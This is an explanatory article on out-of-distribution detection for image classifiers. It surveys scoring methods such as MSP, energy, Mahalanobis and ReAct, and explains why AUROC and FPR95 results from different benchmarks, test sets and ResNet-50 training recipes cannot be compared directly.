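# Fair comparison of out-of-distribution detection methods, and why deep ensembles remain a strong baseline

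## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input unlike its training data. Most models are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same source as the training data. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases where this assumption fails dangerously. A diagnostic system built around a fixed list of diseases will misjudge a patient who has an unlisted one, and a driving system may act on an unfamiliar scene when it should hand control to a human. A detector should flag such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

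### Why a classifier always names a known class

An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called logits, one for each class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, from airplane to truck, so a network trained on it outputs ten logits. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

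p(class i) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Given a photograph of an apple, the network still divides all the probability among its ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, because it has no output for anything else.

The probability seldom spreads evenly over the ten classes when none of them fits the input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class had an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of about 94%. Doubling all three logits raises it to 99.7%, although the ranking of the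 classes stays the same.

The same experiments also suggested that unfamiliar inputs could be detected. Foreign images and noise often received high probabilities, but these were generally lower than the probabilities for familiar kinds of images. A probability of 91% is therefore more informative when we know that familiar digits usually get 99%. Detection starts from that comparison. The task's name also comes from this paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

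### A score and a threshold

A detector screens the inputs of a trained model, the base classifier. For each input x, it computes a number called the OOD score, S(x). If S(x) is below a threshold λ, the detector flags the input as out-of-distribution; otherwise, it accepts the input as familiar. Most papers define the score so that high means familiar, but some use the opposite sign, which only reverses the comparison. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline, and it is still used as one.

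*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule, which is to set the threshold λ so that a high share of familiar inputs, typically 95%, pass. The rule needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is very useful in practice because whoever deploys a classifier rarely knows which ones it will meet. At 95%, the detector wrongly flags about one familiar input in twenty.

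### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a shared benchmark, defines a distribution of image-label pairs as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars with the label "car" meet this condition for a classifier of animals.

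The car is a case of semantic shift, a change in what the input shows. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class looks, as in a blurry photograph of a dog. Strictly speaking, the blurry dog also comes from a different distribution than the sharp training photographs, but most benchmarks define OOD by class. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) hold in *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first version, that "distribution" in image classification should refer to the distribution of labels, so an image is OOD when its class is absent from the training data. This is sensible because a good classifier should still label the blurry dog correctly, whereas any known class it assigns to the car is wrong.

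OOD data also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a small photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a single everyday object, much like the training images, but from a class outside the ten. A house-number digit is far-OOD. Yang and colleagues define near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD sets as also differing obviously in appearance. A detector can therefore succeed on far-OOD images by reacting to style alone. Nearness of meaning is harder to judge for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them.

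OOD detection differs from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on inputs from known classes. If a classifier trained on dogs and cats labels a dog as a cat, the label is wrong, but the input is not OOD.

### Where the score comes from

Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier without retraining it. The largest group computes the score from the classifier's outputs. Besides MSP, the score can be the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related measure, the divergence from an even spread, and its results closely tracked those of MSP.

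Both scores are less reliable when a classifier has many similar classes. If a dog could be either of two breeds, the classifier may split the probability between them, and the low top probability then makes the image seem unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore use the maximum logit, because logits, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

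The energy score from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) combines all the logits. In its usual form, the confidence is the negative energy, −E(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), a smoothed version of the largest logit. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the negative energy by 10, so the energy retains the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number get nearly indistinguishable softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

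Other detectors use the features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training images of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space. They compute the centre of each cloud and one measure of spread shared by all classes, then score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. This distance gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. The method depends on the clouds being roughly Gaussian, but Sun and colleagues tested the features of a trained network and found that they were not. Their own detector, which does not assume a Gaussian shape, rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50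 for CIFAR-10.

Activation shaping alters the features before the classifier computes its logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed that OOD images drive some units of the last hidden layer to unusually high values, which then inflate the logits. ReAct caps every value, by default at the 90th percentile of the values for ID data, and calculates the energy score from the capped values. Classifying with the capped values lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.1% to 73.8%, but one can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original values. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced ASH in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH instead sets the lowest values to zero, often as many as 90% of them. Its main variants then scale up the remaining values or set them all to one constant.

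Some methods change the training instead. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the logits larger, which also raises the network's confidence, as when doubling the logits raised 94% to 99.7% above. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prevent this by holding the length of the logit vector constant during training, so that only changes in its direction can reduce the loss. For one pair of images, ordinary training gave both the ID and the OOD image a confidence of 1.0, while training with the changed loss gave the ID image 0.66 and the OOD image 0.14.

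Outlier exposure trains the classifier with extra images that stand in for OOD data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the training loss that penalises the network for giving these images anything other than equal probabilities for all classes. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took the extra images from a very large collection of small web pictures, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. The method relies on the network also becoming less confident on kinds of OOD data it wasn't trained with, and in their tests it did to a fair extent. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

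A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and it also gives a confidence that one can threshold in the same way. Lu and colleagues put detectors built on large pre-trained models, such as those that link images with text, in a separate category. For these models, the meaning of OOD is shifting because so little is clearly absent from their training data.

### AUROC and FPR95

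To test a detector, researchers run the classifier on a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and measure how well the scores separate the two. Accuracy is a poor measure because it depends on the threshold and on the mix of images. For example, a detector that never flagged an image would be 99% accurate on a test set with 1% OOD images.

The most common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

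Suppose a detector gives eight images these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

Four ID and four OOD images make 16 ID-OOD pairs. The ID image at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD images. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than three, all but the OOD image at 0.97, and the ID image at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%.

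FPR95 is the detector's false positive rate at the single threshold where its true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. The definition is incomplete unless it specifies which class is positive.

If ID is the positive class, the threshold must let through at least 95% of the ID images. With only four images, that means all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four OOD images, at 0.97 and 0.70, also pass, so FPR95 is 50%. If OOD is the positive class instead, the detector must flag all four OOD images, including the one at 0.97. It therefore flags every image scoring 0.97 or below, which wrongly includes three of the four ID images, and the same eight scores now give an FPR95 of 75%.

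FPR95 measures a different failure depending on which class is treated as positive. If ID is positive, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD is positive, it is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs. Only the first version uses a threshold that one can set in advance from ID data.

Some papers treat ID as the positive class and others treat OOD as positive. Liu and colleagues and Djurisic and colleagues use ID, while Hendrycks and colleagues use OOD in their outlier-exposure paper. Yang and colleagues define the metrics of the first OpenOOD benchmark with ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues state the opposite convention for v1.5. AUROC is the same under both conventions. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes also reverses the sign of the scores, so every correctly ordered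 pair stays correctly ordered.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which detector is better, even under the same convention. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers alone, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got slightly worse, falling from 91.9% to 91.0%. These results are consistent because the energy score let fewer OOD images through at the single threshold used for FPR95 but did worse at other thresholds, which AUROC also takes into account.

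Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the rest, the detector raises 495 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 100 OOD inputs, more than four in five of its flags are wrong. Many papers therefore add a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. Like FPR95, AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive.

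## Why can detection scores from different papers not be compared?

An AUROC of 95% describes how well one detector separated one set of ID images from one set of OOD images. If another paper reports 92% for another detector, the gap may come from the detectors, but it may also come from the images, how the researchers tuned each detector, or chance in training. Some of these other factors move scores by tens of points.

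### Papers choose different test sets

Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything a classifier has not learned, so researchers test detectors on existing datasets whose classes differ from the training classes. Zhang and colleagues compared these choices in more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no common combination of in-distribution and OOD datasets. Some papers also used unrealistic or flawed data. Papers continued to choose different datasets after the first OpenOOD benchmark came out.

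A few datasets recur across papers. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) counted the datasets used in 63 papers from 2015 to 2021. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of them, and CIFAR-100 and SVHN each appeared in 57%. Even so, two papers that use CIFAR-10 may have little in common, because it served as in-distribution data in 55 papers and as out-of-distribution data in 39.

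The choice of datasets affects the score because some pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets are much easier to separate than others. A paper that tests mostly on far-OOD data will report a higher average than one that tests mostly on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues found that most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD.

### Some detectors have seen the test data

Many detectors have settings that must be chosen. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2018 as an extension of MSP, has two: the temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax, and the size of a small shift applied to every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. In the master's thesis *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*, Cottier (2020) points out that Liang, Li and Srikant chose these settings on one part of an OOD dataset and tested on another.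 The two parts share no images, but the detector is still tuned to the kind of OOD data it is tested on. This would rarely be possible in use, so the score is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues list the original Mahalanobis detector among those tuned on test data.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* by Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) gives an idea of how much tuning can matter. It compared four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, first with fixed settings and then with the best settings for each pair. One of the four, the paper's own detector POD, needs no such tuning. It computes the average squared distance in feature space from an input to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average. POD beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when ODIN had fixed settings, but on only 8 when ODIN was tuned. With a tenth of the training data, POD beat the Mahalanobis detector on 10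 pairs before tuning and on 6 after it, so tuning changed which of the two won on more pairs.

The best settings also differed between dataset pairs. With the full training data, ODIN's best temperature was 10 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers and 1,000 for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Tajwar and colleagues chose the settings that scored highest on the test itself, so their figures show the largest advantage that tuning over those values could give. But leakage does not explain all of ODIN's success. According to Cottier, later evaluations with fairer tuning confirmed that it performs well against MSP.

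Training can also leak information. If the extra images used for outlier exposure show classes that also appear in the test, the task becomes ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first OpenOOD benchmark had this overlap, which they removed in v1.5. Separate classes may still look alike. For a CIFAR-100 classifier in v1.5, outlier exposure improved on MSP by about 8 points on near-OOD data and by less than 4 points on far-OOD data. The near-OOD data include a dataset similar to the extra training images.

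### Many "unknown" images show known classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that photographs without any of them are hard to find. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

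| Test set | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from ImageNet-21K, closer in meaning | 41.6% |
| COOD | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Classes from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet version | 26.9% |
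| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Selected images from ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs, sorted by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Selected plant species | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. Places has a class "hayfield", while ImageNet has "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Comparing class names does not catch every overlap. The dictionary behind ImageNet does not link "police dog" to any dog breed, but the pictures in that class mostly show German shepherds. Other known objects appear by accident. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, which is an ImageNet class, and the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras. Removing four overlapping classes from Textures therefore only lowered its contamination to 20.0%.

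Known objects in an OOD set can greatly worsen the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a detector flags every truly unfamiliar image and gives the known objects the same scores as ordinary ID images. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so the detector also accepts 95% of the known objects. These make up 57% of the images in Species, so its FPR95 there would be 54% even though it made no real mistakes. Its AUROC would be 71.5%, because it would rank 43% of the OOD images perfectly and the other 57% no better than chance.

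Contamination also penalises better classifiers more than weaker ones. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph labelled as a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A vision transformer, the stronger classifier, recognises the oranges with high confidence, and the test counts this as a failure to detect OOD data. The weaker ResNet-50 misclassifies the image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is so low that the detector flags the image as OOD, and the test counts this as a success.

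To measure the distortion, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and tested the transformer again. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated images had made both detectors look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

Their replacement test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose candidate classes mostly from Species, and the rest from collections of food, indoor objects and scenes, and from websites. For each class they checked dictionary definitions and, where needed, biological sources. Northern elephant seals qualified because they are not sea lions, which are an ImageNet class. Sumatran orangutans would not qualify, because although the scientific name in ImageNet's class covers only the Bornean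 species, the class also includes the general word "orangutan", which also covers the Sumatran species.

The three researchers then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. They displayed the five ImageNet classes a transformer rated most likely beside each image, as a reminder of what to look for. They discarded any image that was ambiguous, contained a partly visible ImageNet object, or lacked the intended OOD object. They also published the 2,715 clean images left from their survey of the older test sets.

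On this cleaner test, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detection methods across many classifiers and found that few consistently beat MSP. The best combination was a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis detector, but its results varied greatly between classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often labelling them sea lions, and 84% of donuts, often labelling them bagels. A transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so it is possible to recognise them.

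An average over NINCO's 64 classes therefore depends heavily on which classes were chosen. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them for variety and difficulty, not at random, so although NINCO removes the contamination, its average does not estimate how often a detector will fail in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each class so that readers can look up the kinds of input that matter to them.

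They also supply 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a failing camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in a set. The Mahalanobis detector, one of its variants and another feature-based method called ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, although all three had done well on natural photographs. An evaluation without such images can miss this weakness.

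### Resizing leaves traces

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers must shrink most other images before a CIFAR classifier can process them. Two popular test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, are shrunken versions of the scene collection LSUN and of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues exclude both from OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial. Tack, Mo and colleagues had already released corrected versions of both in *CSI* (2020).

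Resizing artefacts depend on how the software computes the new pixels. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies a single original pixel, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear resampling blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother picture. A detector can then separate CIFAR images from shrunken ones by their fine texture, regardless of what the images show.

Cottier tested this with a detector that has no neural network. It fits one Gaussian distribution to the raw pixel values of each colour channel and flags images that are unlikely under it. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the detector had an average precision (a measure closely related to AUPR) of 40.1% when bilinear resampling shrank the OOD images and 76.6% when nearest-neighbour resampling did. These figures are averages over eight OOD datasets, only four of which needed resizing, so the effect on those four must have been larger.

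The experiment began as a check on Ahmed and Courville's argument that tests pairing separate datasets are trivial because such a simple detector does well on them. For resized images, Cottier could reproduce their result only with nearest-neighbour resampling. When the OOD images were resampled in the same way as the ID images, the simple detector was far from solving the task, so the flaw was in how the images were prepared and can be fixed.

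### Two fields test the same ability separately

In open-set recognition, a classifier must also detect inputs from unknown classes while still classifying the known ones accurately. Zhang and colleagues regard this as essentially the same goal as OOD detection, but researchers in the two fields developed and compared their methods on separate benchmarks. A strong method from one field could therefore be missing from the other's comparisons.

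The usual tests also differ in difficulty. Open-set recognition papers often split a single dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown. All the images then share a source, size and style, so a detector has to rely on their content. OOD detection papers more often draw the unknowns from a second dataset, which may also differ in lighting, framing or resolution. Cottier notes that splitting one dataset tends to give the harder test.

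Splitting a dataset into known and unknown classes also has drawbacks. With only six known and four unknown classes, the problem is much smaller than most real ones. The result can depend on which classes are left out, and averaging over several splits means training a new classifier for each. Cottier used ten random splits per dataset, each with half the classes unknown, to limit both the amount of training and the influence of any one split.

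### Single runs and tests with no room left

Retraining the same network from a different random start gives a somewhat different classifier, which changes the detector's score. The first OpenOOD benchmark reported one training run per method, while v1.5 reports three, except on ImageNet-1K. For a CIFAR-10 classifier on near-OOD data, Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.25 points for MSP, 1.85 for ODIN and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN averaged 82.9% and the Mahalanobis detector 84.2%, close enough that a single run could plausibly put either one ahead.

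The same paper can mix results from single runs with averages over several runs. Tack and colleagues averaged their main CIFAR-10 results over five runs but reported one run for CIFAR-100 and for a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They also copied some competing scores from earlier papers. The CIFAR-10 score they copied for GOAD, a competing method, was 88.2%, but they got 85.1% when they ran it themselves on a different network.

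Chance matters even more when a test is nearly solved. Cottier's pixel-based detector reached an average precision of at least 97.8% with house numbers as the ID data, whichever resampling method it used, so the thesis dropped house numbers as a training set. If the weakest method scores 98%, better methods can score at most two points higher. Including such a test in an average also makes every detector look stronger.

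### What happens when only the test changes

The faults above could in principle shift every detector's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. To check, several studies ran the same detectors on different tests.

Tajwar and colleagues paired three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with seven OOD datasets, leaving out combinations with many shared classes, which left 16 pairs. All detectors used the same type of network and training procedure. With fixed settings and all the training data, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each beat MSP on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 pairs and MSP on 7. According to them, Mahalanobis did worse because it is hard to estimate how the features vary together from so few images.

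Two small constructed examples help explain why no detection score is best on every test. Each has two ID classes of points on a plane. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all ID points and from the boundary between the classes. MSP becomes more confident away from the boundary, so it gives every OOD point a higher confidence than every ID point and gets an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points. MSP now gets 100% and the distance-based detector 32.5%. Each detector relies on a reasonable assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie, and which assumption holds depends on the test.

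The evidence from real images is weaker than these extremes. Counting wins ignores how large each win was, and six of the 16 pairs used the flawed resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet. The full-data results are also fairly consistent, since both newer detectors usually beat MSP. The change with less training data is harder to dismiss because the test images stayed the same.

Rankings can also change with the definition of OOD. Recalcati and colleagues used the same network, trained to recognise scenes from Places365, in two tests. When the OOD images were house numbers, MSP reached an AUROC of 94.8%, and OODL, which trains a separate one-class classifier on the network's features, reached 99.8%. When the OOD images were ImageNet photographs, excluding classes whose names also appear in Places365, the scores fell to 64.4% for MSP and 71.3% for OODL.

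Some of those ImageNet photographs were doubtful as OOD data. A scene classifier that labels a picture of a bed "bedroom" has given an acceptable answer, although "bed" is not one of its classes. Recalcati and colleagues therefore re-sorted the ImageNet classes, first by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and then by hand, and counted those close to a known scene as ID. OODL kept the highest AUROC under the automatic sorting, but the maximum logit and MSP with a temperature did better on the hand-sorted test, which also included images from another scene collection. The hand sorting may have favoured these two methods because some labels may share the network's biases, such as those about where animals belong.

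The rankings changed even more on medical images. Cottier reports that when Cao and colleagues ran an earlier benchmark on them in 2020, the methods ranked in roughly the reverse of their order on ordinary photographs.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, offer a theory of which changes a classifier can detect at all. Training teaches a classifier to respond to differences between its classes and to ignore everything else. In the simplest case, each class is a Gaussian cloud with centre μᵢ, and the semantic difference space consists of all directions that one can build from the differences between centres:

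S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

For a linear classifier, they prove under mild assumptions that training removes all sensitivity to directions outside S. If an OOD class differs from a known class only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two are indistinguishable, and no score computed from these outputs can separate them. Their extension to non-linear networks needs stronger assumptions, such as independent inputs, so for real networks the claim depends more on the experiments than on the proof.

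Long and colleagues trained two networks on the same images from DomainNet, a collection that labels each image by its object and its style, such as painting or sketch. One network learned to name 300 objects and the other to name five styles. They tested both on new objects in familiar styles. The AUROCs of 15 detection methods lay between 63.1% and 75.8% with the object classifier, but between 49.3% and 52.4%, which is close to chance, with the style classifier. Whether the new objects could be detected depended on what the classifier had learned to distinguish, whichever of the 15 methods was used.

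They also ran ten post-hoc detectors on one ImageNet classifier with eight test sets and concluded that the gaps between test sets were larger than those between detectors. Three of the eight contain known classes with a changed appearance, so low scores on them need not be failures. The conclusion still holds for the other five. Averaged over the ten detectors, AUROC ranges from 71.1% on SSB-hard to 91.3% on iNaturalist, a spread of about 20 points. Averaged over the five test sets, the detectors range from 81.6% to 90.3%, a spread of about 9. Four of the ten show how the ranking changes:

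| AUROC (%) | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.8 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| ASH | 73.1 | 83.2 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| SCALE | 77.2 | 85.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 93.8 |

The nearest-neighbour detector beats MSP by 13.5 points on Textures but loses to it by 8.3 on SSB-hard, so two papers that each used only one of these test sets would rank the methods in opposite order. The best method can still be the same across test sets. SCALE, a newer relative of ASH, came first of the ten on all five, at least for this one classifier.

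In the current version of their study, which cites work from 2026, Long and colleagues find that Textures and iNaturalist are still so easy that they do little to distinguish strong detectors. They recommend SSB-hard for further research because a simple classifier, trained on the network's features to separate SSB-hard images from ImageNet images, reached an AUROC of 96.8%, far above any detector. But that classifier had seen labelled examples from SSB-hard, so it could learn to call even images of known classes OOD. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images do show known classes, as Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated, a detector that treated those images as familiar and made no other mistakes would score only about 79%. SCALE's 77.2% may therefore leave much less room for improvement than the classifier's score suggests.

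## How much does the result depend on the classifier being tested?

SCALE came first on all five ImageNet test sets in Long and colleagues' comparison, but they ran every detector on the same classifier. A post-hoc detector uses only the outputs and features of its base classifier, so its performance depends on both the detector and the classifier. Another classifier with the same architecture and training images can give a very different result. In one case below, switching to such a classifier raised a detector's FPR95 from 17% to 89%.

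### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The classifiers differ only in their training recipe, meaning the loss, schedule, regularisation and data augmentation (ways of altering the training images). One uses the original ResNet-50 recipe. The largest groups use data augmentation (22 networks), adversarial training on images altered to cause errors (15), and newer recipes designed for high accuracy (10). None was optimised for OOD detection.

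The eight OOD datasets fall into four categories. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD. Small greyscale images of digits and clothing are "extreme", and NINCO's simple artificial images are "synthetic". Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for each classifier, using held-out ID and OOD images, because the usual defaults were chosen on classifiers with ordinary training.

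The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists every classifier with its accuracy and its average detection results over all detectors and datasets. Eight of them show the range:

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest version | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 89.1 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
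| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 | 52.9 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 58.9 |
| A1 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 57.9 |
| A1h | 80.2 | 75.7 | 69.1 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 62.9 |

The TorchVision 2 recipe produced the most accurate of the 56 classifiers, but that classifier had the second-lowest mean AUROC. All ten newer recipes beat the original in accuracy but did worse at detection, by 2 to 15 points. Accuracy alone does not explain these losses. AugMix and MixUp gave nearly equal accuracy, but their AUROCs were almost 6 points apart, and those of A1 and A1h differed by 9.

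The average over 21 detectors could fall without changing their ranking, if every detector lost about the same amount. Krumpl and colleagues therefore used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%. The choice of detector alone accounted for only 7% and the choice of classifier alone for 10%, but the particular combination of the two accounted for 21%. When they left out near-OOD data, on which all detectors do poorly, the combination's share rose to about a third.

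These percentages depend on which classifiers and datasets the study included. They would be different without classifiers that had strong adversarial training or datasets of digit images. But the combination's share stayed at or above 16% when any one OOD category was left out, so no single category produces the result.

SCALE again had the best average rank, but it was only 5.2 out of 21 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 6.2). GRAM, a 2020 detector that checks how activations vary together in shallow and deep layers, was second at 6.5. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all got their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test detectors. GRAM lost less when the recipe changed, on average 1.7% of the AUROC it had on the original network.

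For one pair of detectors, the supplement shows the order reversing. These are FPR95 values with iNaturalist as the OOD data:

| FPR95 (%), lower is better | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 30.6 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| ReAct | 16.8 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct nearly halves the error of the maximum logit on the original network, but it is 11 points worse than the maximum logit on the TorchVision 2 network. A paper that tested only the original network would report only the improvement, even though both networks fit the description "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet".

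The study tested only one classifier for most recipes, so it cannot separate the effect of a recipe from random variation in training. Such variation is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, because the spread between training runs that Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 was far smaller than the 15-point gap between the original network and TorchVision 2. Differences of a point or two between recipes are less certain.

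### How training changes the scores

A network computes the logit of class i from the feature vector h and a weight vector wᵢ that it learns for that class:

fᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ + bᵢ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector, θᵢ is the angle between h and wᵢ, and bᵢ is a constant. A recipe can change the lengths, the angles or both. The maximum logit and the energy score depend on all of them. The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the direction of h, and ReAct depends on how large the individual values in h are.

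Many recipes for high accuracy change the lengths by changing the labels. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and divides the label between the two classes. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. With smoothed labels, larger logits don't always reduce the loss. If smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1.

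Smaller logits alone would not hurt every detector. If every logit of every image shrank by the same factor, the order of the images by maximum logit would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. The order by MSP or energy could change, because the exponential in both formulas is sensitive to scale. Detection by maximum logit gets worse only if the values for ID and OOD images overlap more, which Krumpl and colleagues observed with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2.

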